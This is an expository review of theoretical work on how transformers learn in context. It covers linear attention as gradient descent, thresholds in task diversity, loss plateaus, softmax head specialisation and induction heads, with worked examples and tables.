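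More layers can take more steps. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) describes weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed by hand to do this. With these weights, a layer also subtracts the rule's current prediction from each y. In the example, the labels become 1, −1 and 0, and the next layer works on these remaining errors. The answer improves to 2.33 after the second step and 2.56 after the third.

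Progress is slow because the inputs vary three times as much along the direction (1, 1) as along (1, −1). Multiplying b by the inverse of the matrix describing this spread would give the exact solution, u = (2, −1), in a single step. This is called preconditioning, and a trained Γ can apply this correction only for the typical spread of the training prompts.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked whether training can find such weights, and showed that the best single linear layer takes one preconditioned step. If the inputs have covariance Λ, the trained matrix is

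Γ = (Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ) I)/N)⁻¹,

as Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. For inputs with equal spread in all directions, this reduces to the divisor 1 + (d + 1)/N that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found. The term with 1/N shrinks the answer when the prompt is short, because b is then a noisy estimate.

### How many training tasks are enough

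Zhang, Frei and Bartlett assumed unlimited training prompts, each with a new task. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, instead drew k task vectors once and built n training prompts, each using one of the k. They tested the layer on these tasks and on new ones. A large gap between the two errors means the layer has memorised its training tasks.

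They solved the model in the limit of large d, with N and k growing in proportion to d and n in proportion to d². A prompt needs about d examples to determine w, and the layer has about d² weights to learn. For long prompts, plentiful training data and no noise, the gap is

1 − k/d if k is less than d, and zero if k is greater.

On this scale, a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. With d = 100, the gap is 0.5 after training on 50 tasks, 0.1 after 90 and zero after 100. Fifty task vectors span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, so training gives the layer no information about a new task vector's components in the other 50.

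With shorter prompts the change is less abrupt, and for large k the gap shrinks in proportion to d/k. Lu and colleagues compare linear attention with an ideal memoriser, which stores the k training tasks and weights each one by how well it fits the prompt. The number of training tasks needed to do well on new tasks grows exponentially with d for the memoriser but only in proportion to d for linear attention. This is good evidence that linear attention learns a general method.

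The number of training prompts also has a threshold. The table gives the error on new tasks for d = 100 and a noise variance of 0.01, in the limit of long prompts, unlimited tasks and no regularisation.

| Training prompts | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.52 |
| 9,000 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 1.01 |
| 11,000 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 |

The error peaks near 10,000 prompts, where the layer has just enough weights to fit every training answer, including the noise. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. Lu and colleagues found that regularisation flattens the peak, and they doubt the peak occurs in language models, which train on most of their text only once.

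Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations of the linear model agree with it. Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with softmax, some of them with MLPs. The theory predicts that the number of prompts at which a model can no longer fit all its training answers grows as d to the power 2. In these transformers the power was between 1.66 and 2.13, depending on the architecture. In a transformer with two softmax layers and MLPs, the gap between old and new tasks closed when k was somewhat below d. Raventós and colleagues had already found a threshold in task diversity in experiments in 2023, so the linear model explains a known effect in small transformers.

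The value k = d applies only when task vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* solves a version in which the tasks share a low-rank structure, and finds a sharp transition that depends on that structure. Nobody knows the corresponding dimension for the tasks in ordinary text, so the theory supports the claim that task diversity matters but can't predict how many tasks a language model needs.

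### Sudden and gradual learning

The simplest training course is the one that Bai and Huang (2026) solved in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*. They fixed the value matrix and trained only the merged query-key matrix. With its d(d + 1) relevant weights in one list θ, gradient flow is

dθ/dt = c − Aθ,

where the matrix A and the vector c follow from the training prompts and the weight decay. Along each eigenvector of A, the weights approach their final value exponentially, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. The solution needs no infinite limit, so it predicts individual training runs on particular datasets.

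For d = 10, N = 100 and 10 training prompts, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new prompts rose. With 100 training prompts, the error on new prompts kept falling. Bai and Huang attribute the difference to task diversity, but every prompt in their model has its own task, so adding tasks also adds prompts. Ten prompts provide information about at most 10 of the 110 directions in weight space, so the memorisation could equally come from too few prompts or too few tasks. The theory of Lu and colleagues varies the number of prompts and the number of tasks separately.

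A linear equation like this one can't produce a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss. Zhang, Singh and colleagues obtained such drops by training the value weights as well. The answer then contains a product of two trained weights, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If both start small, both learn slowly until they have grown. When the inputs have equal spread in all directions, Γ is a multiple γ(t) of the identity, with

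γ(t) = E / [(1 + (d + 1)/N)(E − 1) + √d/w₀²], E = e^(2√d t),

where w₀ is the initial size of the weights. For d = 4, N = 31 and w₀ = 0.01, γ stays below 10% of its final value for 1.9 units of time and then reaches 90% within another 1.1. Starting with weights a hundred times smaller extends the wait to 4.2 units, but the rise still takes 1.1.

In the simplest model with separate query and key matrices, each head has one query vector and one key vector, so the model's output contains products of three trained factors. The heads learn one direction of the inputs at a time, starting with the direction of largest variance. Between drops in the loss, the model performs regression using only the directions learned so far, a method called principal component regression.

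In one experiment, four-dimensional inputs had variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along their main directions. The loss started at 1 and fell in steps to about 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and finally 0.14. If the weights for each direction start equally small, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the square of its variance, so the last direction takes 16 times as long as the first. Heads whose query and key matrices have higher rank learn several directions in quick succession, because a value weight that has grown for one direction speeds up learning of the others. With eight directions and matrices of rank 4, the loss had only two clear plateaus.

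Models with merged and separate matrices reach the same solution, but the loss falls in a single drop when the matrices are merged and in steps when they are separate. A theorist who merges them for convenience can therefore describe the trained model correctly but misdescribe how it learns. The one-third law for attention has a similar weakness, because its exponent changes if both matrices grow.

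Zhang, Singh and colleagues found the same difference in small softmax models, with one drop for merged matrices and several for separate ones. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus in the linear models, and the largest gave a smooth decline. Singh and colleagues observed in 2023 that transformers sometimes acquire in-context learning and lose it later in training. Neither linear model can reproduce this. On pure regression prompts the trained solution is a stable minimum, so the ability stays.

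### When more layers help

One layer takes one gradient step. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) worked out how much further steps help. In their basic model, ℓ layers share the same matrix Γ, and each takes a step of size proportional to 1/ℓ. How much depth helps depends on the inputs in the training prompts.

| Spread of the inputs | Trained Γ | Does depth help when prompts are very long? |
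|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | Multiple of the identity | No |
| Uneven, the same in every prompt | Inverse of the inputs' covariance | No |
| Uneven, rotated at random for each prompt | Multiple of the identity | Yes |

For equally spread inputs without noise, a single layer has a loss of 1/(1 + N/d), where N is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. This comes from minimising Bordelon and colleagues' formula for the loss, although they print the square of this result. An infinitely deep model has a loss of 1 − N/d when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and zero otherwise. Depth can therefore reduce the loss from 0.5 to zero when there are as many examples as dimensions, but only from about 0.05 to zero when there are 20 times as many examples as dimensions.

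If the inputs are spread unevenly but always in the same way, one layer can learn the exact correction. Bordelon and colleagues also calculated the error when this correction is applied to inputs with a different spread. Suppose the inputs in a new, long prompt have r times the training variance in some direction. The squared error in that direction, relative to always answering zero, is (1 − r)^(2ℓ) with ℓ layers. For r = 1.5 this is 0.25 with one layer and 0.004 with four. For r = 3 it is 4 with one layer and 256 with four, so extra layers make the error much larger.

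Random rotation prevents the model from memorising a correction, and it has to learn plain gradient descent, which works for any rotation. Steps that are too large diverge in the high-variance directions, so the low-variance ones need many layers. Suppose the variance along the k-th direction falls as k^(−ν), and the part of the answer that depends on directions beyond the k-th falls as k^(−νa). Then ℓ layers can resolve directions with a variance down to about 1/ℓ, which are roughly the first ℓ^(1/ν). The loss from the remaining directions is proportional to ℓ^(−a). A model of width m can represent only about m directions, which adds a loss proportional to m^(−νa). The whole law is

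L ≈ c_t t^(−a/(2+a)) + c_m m^(−νa) + c_ℓ ℓ^(−a) + c_N N^(−νa).

Liu and Gore's formula for language models also has separate terms for training time, width and depth, but its exponents are fixed at 1/3, 1 and 1, while those of Bordelon and colleagues depend on the data. Bordelon and colleagues' exponents imply that the best depth grows as m^ν, where m is the width, so for ν = 1.5 a model twice as wide should be 2.8 times as deep. In Liu and Gore's formula, the best depth is always proportional to the width.

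If a and ν are both close to 1, the two formulas have nearly the same exponents, although one model has no softmax. The time exponent also has the same mathematical origin in both models, because for a = 1 the loss and its slope depend on γ in the same way as they depend on the coldness in the output-layer model. Exponents of 1/3, 1 and 1 in a language model are therefore also compatible with a quite different mechanism that doesn't involve softmax. However, the time exponents no longer match when gradient descent acts on the separate weight matrices, because the exponent then becomes 5a/(5a + 2), which is 5/7 for a = 1.

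Bordelon and colleagues also trained softmax attention models with Adam and found that depth still helped, which supports the qualitative result but not the particular exponents.

### What changes when the softmax returns

Softmax attention can imitate linear attention by combining the outputs of several heads. When the scores s_i are small, softmax gives example i a weight of about (1 + s_i − s̄)/N, where s̄ is the average score. Adding a second head with scores −s_i and the opposite output sign cancels the constant part. The combined output is then roughly proportional to Σ(s_i − s̄)y_i, which is linear attention with the average score subtracted from each score.

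Training produces this arrangement. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports that in trained multi-head softmax models, the heads' output weights sum to zero, and each has the same sign as its head's query-key weights. The models' answers closely match one step of gradient descent with a correction of this kind. In high dimensions with noisy data, their error is comparable to the best possible.

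Deeper transformers don't always learn plain gradient descent, even for regression. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this literature, the models of von Oswald and colleagues could also learn corrections for the curvature of the loss, and those of Akyürek and colleagues could emulate ridge regression, which solves for w directly. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues saw gradient descent only in their smaller models. Lu and colleagues see no consensus on which algorithm full transformers use for this task.

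Softmax and linear attention also change differently as the amount of training data grows. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a single layer trained to output the previous token at each position, an operation that induction heads rely on. Their theory gives the most probable attention pattern for a given amount of training data. Softmax attention stays evenly spread until there are about 300 training sequences, then jumps to the pattern that copies the previous token. Linear attention first learns to attend to all tokens equally, then sharpens gradually. Networks trained with Adam behaved the same way.

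The jump in softmax attention occurs as the amount of data increases, while the drops in the linear regression models occur over training time and come from small initial weights. A sudden improvement in a language model could have either cause, so its resemblance to one of these curves doesn't identify the mechanism.

### Tests on language models

These regression models all train on prompts of the same form as the test prompts, whereas language models train on ordinary text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product. Shen and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that the weights of real language models do so. The regression results establish only the first claim. An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, makes a similar complaint about the paper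 by von Oswald and colleagues. After reading the abstract, the post's author had expected the paper to explain how GPT learns from examples.

Shen and colleagues compared the hand-constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. At LLaMA's size, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence that LLaMA computes something different, because rotating the coordinates of the token vectors would fill the constructed matrices with non-zero entries without changing what they compute.

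The order of the examples provides a better test, because gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, and its predictions varied much more than those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, including copies trained on one example at a time. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not an approximate one. A token in a language model can't attend to later tokens, so with several layers the remaining error for each example would depend on the examples before it, and order would matter.

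They also compared the predictions directly on four text-classification datasets. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples in its prompt or fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The prompted model was also usually more accurate than the fine-tuned one. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 36% to 49% with eight examples and reached 65% to 75% only with 512.

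These results are strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' 2023 claim that in-context learning is a hidden form of fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about the regression theory, in which the forward pass updates a small internal rule in a few steps without changing the model's weights. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate such a rule by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, and again found a mismatch. But they could not search everywhere else the rule might be, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

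Later work also treats prompting and fine-tuning as different processes. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient updates act more like examples in a prompt, which would be unnecessary if they already did. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which fine-tuning a language model on one task made it worse at learning other tasks from examples. It uses linear attention to study how fine-tuning changes the attention weights and how this affects in-context learning. The solvable model helps explain this side effect whether or not language models run gradient descent internally.

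The main rival explanation is that the model uses the examples to select among abilities it already has. *Learning without training* (2025) traces this view to Reynolds and McDonell, who questioned in 2021 whether any real learning takes place in the prompt. The ideal memoriser of Lu and colleagues is a toy version of this selection, because it chooses among tasks it has memorised. A language model has been trained on so many tasks that choosing well among them could look like learning.

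Prompts with numerical answers could help separate these explanations. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, gives an answer that is linear in the labels, however many steps it takes. In the worked example, raising the third label from 1 to 2 raises the one-step answer by exactly 1, whatever the other labels are. If a model instead chooses among known tasks, its answer should stay the same after a small change to one label and change abruptly once another task fits better. This test could show whether the model is fitting a rule to the examples or recognising a familiar one. It could not single out gradient descent, because ridge regression is also linear in the labels.

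## Attention with softmax: how a head learns which token to read

Every example in a regression prompt carries some information about the answer, so a linear head can add up contributions from all of them. In text, the answer often depends on a single token. A softmax head can put almost all of its attention on one token, but it first has to learn which one.

### Why softmax is harder to solve

In linear attention, each token's weight depends only on its own score. Softmax divides by a sum over all tokens, so every score affects every weight. Theorists therefore can't average the contributions one token at a time. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by replacing softmax with the error function erf, an S-shaped curve applied to each score separately.

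Theorists can keep the softmax by studying high-dimensional limits. With Gaussian tokens, a head's average loss depends only on a few order parameters, such as the overlaps of its weights with the hidden directions in the data, and a computer can evaluate this loss with the softmax included. If the number of training examples grows along with the dimension of the token vectors, the overlaps are also nearly the same for almost every dataset, so a few equations determine them. However, the number of tokens usually has to stay fixed, and it is often only two or three.

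*Attention-based PCA* (2026) gives another solution for very long prompts, using the fact that softmax attention over infinitely many Gaussian tokens is linear. Multiplying a Gaussian density by e^(u·x) moves its mean by Σu, where Σ is the covariance of the tokens, and leaves its shape unchanged. A head with scores u · x therefore outputs Σu, and doubling the scores doubles the output. This linearity makes the model solvable but removes what distinguishes softmax from linear attention. With L tokens, the formula fails once the standard deviation of the scores approaches √(2 ln L), which is 3.7 for a thousand tokens, because the few highest-scoring tokens then take most of the weight, so it does not describe a head that singles out one token.

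### Reading by position and reading by content

Cui and colleagues solved a head that can choose tokens by their position alone (positional attention) or by their content (semantic attention). The student head adds a fixed position vector p_i to each token x_i and computes a number s_i proportional to Q · (x_i + p_i), where Q is the only trained vector. The score between positions i and j is s_i s_j.

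The teacher takes a share ω of its attention from a fixed table of weights and the rest from the tokens' content, through a hidden vector Q*. In the main example, sentences have two tokens, ω is 0.3, and the table gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other.

The student can match the table by pointing Q along the position vectors, which are opposite for the two positions. If s₁ = 0.45 and s₂ = −0.45, each token's score is 0.2 with itself and −0.2 with the other token, so softmax gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Q can instead point along Q*, so that the scores depend on the tokens' content. The equations for the order parameters have one positional solution, in which Q overlaps with the position vectors but not with Q*, and one semantic solution, in which Q overlaps with Q* but not with the position vectors.

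The positional solution has the lower training loss when α = n/d, the number of training sentences divided by the length of the token vectors, is below a critical value α_c. Above α_c, the semantic solution has the lower loss, and the best weights jump from one direction to the other at α_c. The semantic solution plausibly needs more data because the student has to estimate all d entries of Q* from examples, whereas the position vectors are the same in every sentence. α_c has no simple formula, but it generally rises with ω because the content then makes up a smaller part of the target.

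Cui and colleagues also trained a baseline that learns one fixed weight for each pair of positions and ignores content. In the example, the baseline beats the attention head while the head is in its positional phase. Token content still affects the head's scores in that phase, which adds noise. In every setting they tried, the head did better than the baseline only at or above α_c, once it read content.

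Simulations with d = 1,000 and two-token sentences agreed well with the equations. However, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent close to the solution they expected, using the teacher's weights for the semantic solution. From random starts, training reached either solution or got stuck in a third solution.

### Finding the one relevant token

In the single-location regression task of Marion and colleagues, the head can identify the token to read only by its content. One token, at a random position in a sequence of L tokens, has its mean shifted along a hidden direction k*. The answer is the dot product of this token and a second hidden direction v*. The head needs k* to find the token and v* to read it. In their language example, the task is to judge the sentiment of the second of two sentences, so k* would represent "a word of sentiment in the second sentence" and v* would represent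 "positive or negative".

Ordinary linear regression on the whole sequence fails because it gives each position a fixed coefficient. In the setting that Marion and colleagues simulated, its squared error is (L − 1)/(L − ½) times that of always answering zero, where L is the number of tokens. This ratio is 0.67 for two tokens and 0.95 for ten.

The attention head has two trained vectors, k and v, and computes Σ erf(λ k · x_i)(v · x_i). With a suitable λ, the relevant token's score is large enough to bring erf close to 1, while the other scores stay near zero. If k and v equal the hidden directions, the relative error for ten tokens with 400 entries each and λ = 0.1 is 0.23. The error goes to zero as the number of entries per token grows, provided that λ shrinks at a suitable rate and the number of tokens, L, grows more slowly than the number of entries.

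Marion and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds both directions if k and v start without certain overlaps, such as one between k and v*. In simulations with ten tokens of 400 entries each, it also succeeded from random starts, but it did so consistently only when λ decreased during training. The vector v aligned with its target much faster than k did.

Dohmatob (2025), in *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers*, restored the softmax using ideas from the random energy model, which physicists use for systems whose states have independent random energies. That model's central quantity is a sum of exponentials of random numbers, like the denominator of a softmax. For example, with 1,000 tokens of 400 entries each and a head with k = k*, the irrelevant tokens have standard Gaussian scores and together add about 999 × e^(1/2), or 1,650, to the denominator. The relevant token's score is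 about √200, or 14.1, which adds e^14.1, or 1.4 million, so that token gets 99.9% of the weight. Dohmatob derived an exact formula for the error in terms of the overlaps and proved that, under broad conditions, gradient descent converges to the hidden directions.

Duranthon and colleagues compared softmax and linear attention heads on a version with a weaker signal, in which the relevant token's projection on k* lies √ν standard deviations above the others on average. With unlimited data, the best linear head has an error of

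L(L − 1)/(L² + ν(L − 1)),

where always answering zero has an error of 1. For a strong signal this is about L/ν. (The paper prints L/((L − 1)ν), which agrees with its own formula only for two tokens.) The softmax error falls exponentially with ν. In a second version, the relevant token is simply the one with the highest projection on k*. The table gives the errors for both versions, with ν = 25 in the first.

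| Tokens | Linear, shifted token | Softmax, shifted token | Linear, highest projection | Softmax, highest projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | Below 0.0004 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.28 | Below 0.003 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.79 | Below 0.04 | 0.93 | 0 |

The linear head gets worse in longer sequences because every irrelevant token adds noise. Softmax approaches the zeros in the last column only as its scores grow without limit, so a head with this task is a plausible place to look for the late growth of attention logits.

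The division in softmax also helps when sequences vary in length. Suppose sequences have one, two or three tokens equally often and nothing marks the relevant token. The best strategy is to average the tokens, which softmax does at any length, giving an error of 0.39. A linear head has to use the same weight per token at every length, so its error is higher, at 0.50.

With limited data, softmax no longer reaches the lowest possible error, but it beat linear attention in all the settings that Duranthon and colleagues tested. Their simulations agreed closely with the theory. They used three tokens and were comparable in size to a dataset of 10,000 examples in which each token has 10,000 entries.

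### Why the loss waits and then drops

These results describe where training ends, while Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how long a head takes to focus on one token. In their task, the model must output W*x_T, where W* is a fixed matrix and x_T is the last of T random tokens, each with d entries. The model learns a matrix W and one attention score for each position. The scores don't depend on the tokens' content, so the model is much simpler than a real head.

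At first every position gets a weight of 1/T, so the relevant token has little influence on the output and W learns slowly. The attention scores get no useful gradient until W has begun to align with W*. After that, each helps the other. Two numbers describe the process: the alignment w of W with W*, and the lead Δa of the last token's score over the others. Near the start,

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa)/(√d T) and dΔa/dt ≈ w/(√d T).

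From these equations, Zucchet and colleagues estimate the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε as

(√d T/2) ln(ε√d T).

For d = 64, T = 512 and ε = 0.8, this gives about 16,600 units of time. The power law they fitted to simulations, 1.51 T^0.99 d^0.49, gives about 5,600. The formula is too high because its linear approximation leaves out the exponential in the softmax. Early in training, the last token's weight is about e^Δa/T. If one keeps this expression, both rates gain a factor e^Δa, so dΔa/dw = w and Δa = w²/2. The equation for w becomes

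dw/dt = e^(w²/2)/(√d T),

and its solution shoots up at t = √(π/2) √d T, or about 5,100. The logarithm disappears, leaving the exponents 1 and 1/2 that the simulations show. Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the wait, and doubling d makes it 1.4 times as long.

Repeated data shortens the plateau. If the relevant token appears B times in each sequence, always at the same positions, it starts with B times the attention weight, and the plateau is B times shorter. Repetition across sequences also helps. When one particular token takes the relevant position with probability p, the plateau shrinks by a factor of about √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 0.5. The model quickly learns what W should do with the repeated token. This draws attention to the right position, which speeds up learning for the other tokens. The advantage is temporary, because the model sees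 the other tokens less often and eventually learns them more slowly.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers with two layers and four heads on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant position varied and a feature of the input marked it. The plateau and the sudden drop remained, but the plateau's length grew as d^1.29 T^0.80. The optimizer, the architecture and the task all affected these exponents, so the theory predicts the direction of each effect but not its size.

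Their most realistic test was associative recall, in which the model sees pairs of symbols and has to predict the second symbol of a pair when the first reappears. Transformers solve it with an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made learning take 4.8 times as long. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast, even when the test data had no repetition. But too much repetition taught the model shortcuts that failed on the test data, such as choosing the most frequent partner. The vocabularies in the reported example runs had at most a few hundred symbols, and all the sequences were synthetic.

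Lavie and colleagues use a different calculation to explain why their softmax head jumps to copying the previous token once it has enough training data. They assign random weights to the network, condition on the training data, and integrate out the weights to get the probability of each attention pattern. They consider patterns that mix equal attention to all tokens with attention to the previous token, and the two mixing coefficients serve as order parameters.

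The negative logarithm of this probability is lowest at the most probable pattern. One part of it is larger for patterns that are unlikely under random weights, and the other is larger for patterns that give more error on the training data. With softmax, it has two separate minima, one for nearly even attention and one for copying, and the most probable pattern jumps to copying when that minimum becomes the lower one. With linear attention, the lowest point moves continuously.

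The head in Cui and colleagues' model jumps for the same reason, because one solution replaces another, separate one as the data increases. But that head switches from attending by position to attending by content, whereas Lavie and colleagues' head switches from even attention to a positional pattern, copying the previous token. Lavie and colleagues checked their jump by sampling networks from the posterior and by training with Adam, in both cases with one layer, one head and random sequences.

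### How several heads divide the work

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* extends the single-location task to several heads. The relevant token is now shifted along a different mixture of F hidden directions in each sequence, and the model has to output the token itself. Its output is the unweighted average of H heads' outputs.

Training has two phases. In the first, all heads turn together towards the average shift, which takes a number of examples proportional to the token length D. In the second, the heads begin to differ, which happens only after a number of examples proportional to D ln D. In a simulation with D = 10,000, ten tokens and two heads, the first phase took about one unit of time and the heads separated after about ten. The extra factor of ln D arises because the heads start out almost identical with respect to the remaining directions, and their small random differences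 grow exponentially but take time to become large enough to matter.

The heads then learn the directions one after another, starting with the one along which the shift varies most. For each direction, half of the heads respond to a positive shift and half to a negative one. With two directions and four heads, each head gets a different combination of signs. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found a similar order in linear attention, but there each head learned a single direction.

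In this model, redundant heads increase the error. The weights of a softmax head always add up to one, so a head that doesn't pick out the relevant token has to put weight on other tokens. Suppose there are five tokens and two heads. One head puts all its weight on the relevant token, and the other spreads its weight evenly. Their average gives the relevant token a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. The squared error is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.2, whereas the first head alone would have no error.

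One remedy, called softmax-1, adds a trainable constant to the denominator, so a head with low scores can have a total weight below one. Another, which the paper calls Bayes-softmax, divides by a sum over all heads, so heads with high scores get most of the weight. With enough heads, Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest possible error when the number of possible shifts is finite. A related method adds extra tokens as attention sinks, where a head can put its weight without harming the output.

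In a model trained with eight heads and four hidden directions, about four heads could be removed without much loss. This agrees with earlier findings that many heads in real transformers are dispensable. The harm from redundant heads may not carry over to real transformers as well, because the model lacks an output matrix W_O, which could shrink a useless head's contribution. However, W_O is the same for every input, so it can't silence a head only in the sequences where that head isn't useful. In models of in-context regression, by contrast, redundant heads do no harm in the limit.

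### What depth, feed-forward layers and natural text change

Nearly all of this theory concerns a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) identifies only two earlier analyses of how multi-layer softmax attention trains, and both use sequences generated from simple causal graphs.

Deep models are easier to analyze if one asks for the best possible error rather than how training proceeds. In the attention-indexed models of Boncoraglio and colleagues, the correct output depends on the tokens only through pair scores of the form x_aᵀ S x_b, with one hidden matrix S for each layer. These models include stacks of attention layers, because each layer only takes weighted sums of the tokens it receives. Every later score is therefore a weighted sum of the original pair scores. A symmetric d × d matrix S has about d²/2 independent entries, so the number of examples has to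 grow as d².

Boncoraglio and colleagues calculated the error of an ideal learner that knows how the data were generated, and found in simulations that an averaged form of gradient descent came close to that error. *Inductive Bias and Spectral Properties of Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) instead studies ordinary training with weight decay, and derives exact training and test errors for a single head.

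Feed-forward layers (MLPs) would break this reduction because they apply a nonlinear function to each vector. The later vectors are then no longer weighted sums of the original tokens, and the original pair scores no longer determine the later scores. MLPs would probably also affect the timing, since attention has to wait for W in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, and MLPs perform part of W's function in a transformer. Extra attention layers can also lengthen the wait. In associative recall, the two layers of the induction head formed at the same time. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the steep dependence on the number of pairs arises because each layer has to wait for the other.

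The synthetic sequences leave out two features of training on natural text: some tokens are far more common than others, and the model learns its token vectors. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a one-layer softmax transformer. Its theory uses sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with one common token and many rare ones.

The embeddings and the output matrix first learn how common each token is. Attention hardly changes during this stage because its gradient vanishes when all weights are small. Then the query and key matrices grow exponentially along one direction, and every token attends more to the common token. This focus later weakens because the growing attention moves the embeddings of the common and rare tokens in opposite directions. Finally, small differences among the rare tokens open a new direction in the embeddings,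 and the cycle starts again.

Chen and colleagues observed the same stages in experiments on WikiText and TinyStories, which is the best evidence that a solved model of softmax attention describes learning from real text. The experiments also reveal a limitation of the models with fixed token vectors, where nothing makes a head lose focus once it attends to the right token. When the embeddings are trained too, that focus can be temporary, so a head's attention pattern halfway through training may be a poor guide to its final pattern.

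## What solved models have explained inside large models

Research on small models has produced three candidate explanations of what happens inside large language models: a circuit that copies repeated text, formulas for the weights early in training, and an account of why attention concentrates on a single token. The copying circuit has the best evidence, including interventions on language models, but it explains less of the models' behavior than its discoverers expected.

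### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues introduced induction heads in their 2021 study of attention-only transformers. They trained small models on text and then rewrote each one as an exactly equivalent sum of terms that a person can read. The models are solved in an unusual sense, because no equation predicts their trained weights.

The rewriting works because an attention-only transformer is linear apart from its softmaxes, if one ignores normalisation. With the attention weights held fixed, each layer multiplies the token vectors by matrices and adds the result. The logits are therefore a sum with one term for every path from an input token to the output. A model with no layers has only the direct path, which is the embedding matrix times the output matrix. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram frequencies, which are how often one token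 follows another.

An attention layer adds one term per head, and two tables describe each term. One table gives the attention score between any two tokens. The other gives how much reading a token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries are often easy to interpret. For example, a head may read "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and reading "keep" may raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". This makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because the two tables can't represent which preposition goes with which noun. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the trained weights.

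"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" classified 10 of the 12 attention heads in a one-layer model as mainly copying, meaning that reading a token raised the probability of predicting the same token. These heads could copy a token only to places where it commonly fits, and they had no record of what had preceded it earlier in the text.

With two layers, one head can use another head's output. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Byron wrote. Ada", and the model should predict "Byron". A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the next position. A head in the second layer compares the current token, "Ada", with these copies. In the table, a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0.

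| Position | Token | Copy of the previous token | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | None | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Byron | Ada | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | wrote | Byron | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | . | wrote | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | Ada | . | 0 | 0.007 |

The second head puts 97% of its attention on "Byron" and raises the logit of the token it attends to. A score of 5 would be too low in a long text, because among 1,000 tokens it would get only 13% of the attention, while a score of 10 would get 96%.

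This circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it should also work on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right positions. The trained matrices also had the matching and copying properties that the explanation requires. To check that they hadn't overlooked anything, they removed all the terms in which information passes through two heads in a row, and the loss barely changed. In this small model, the first layer affects the second mainly by changing where the second layer's heads attend.

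The 2021 study didn't explain why training produces the circuit, but in 2024 Nichani, Damian and Lee proved that gradient descent produces it in a simplified two-layer attention-only transformer. They used sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Each sequence has its own transition probabilities, which the model has to infer from the sequence. In the proof, the gradient of the first layer's attention measures how much information one position carries about another, and in a Markov chain neighbouring positions carry the most. The first layer therefore learns to attend to the previous token, which gives the second layer the information it needs for matching. The proof makes it plausible that language models learn the circuit but doesn't guarantee it, because text isn't a Markov chain.

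Induction heads appear in language models. The standard test, which *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes, uses a prompt in which the same sequence of 1,000 common tokens appears twice. A head's induction score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its match in the first copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a head with a score between 0.87 and 0.98 in each of eight small open models. A random head would score about 0.01.

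A high induction score shows only that a head attends in the right pattern. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) therefore removes a model's most induction-like heads and compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of control on synthetic sequences whose structure the model had to infer from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

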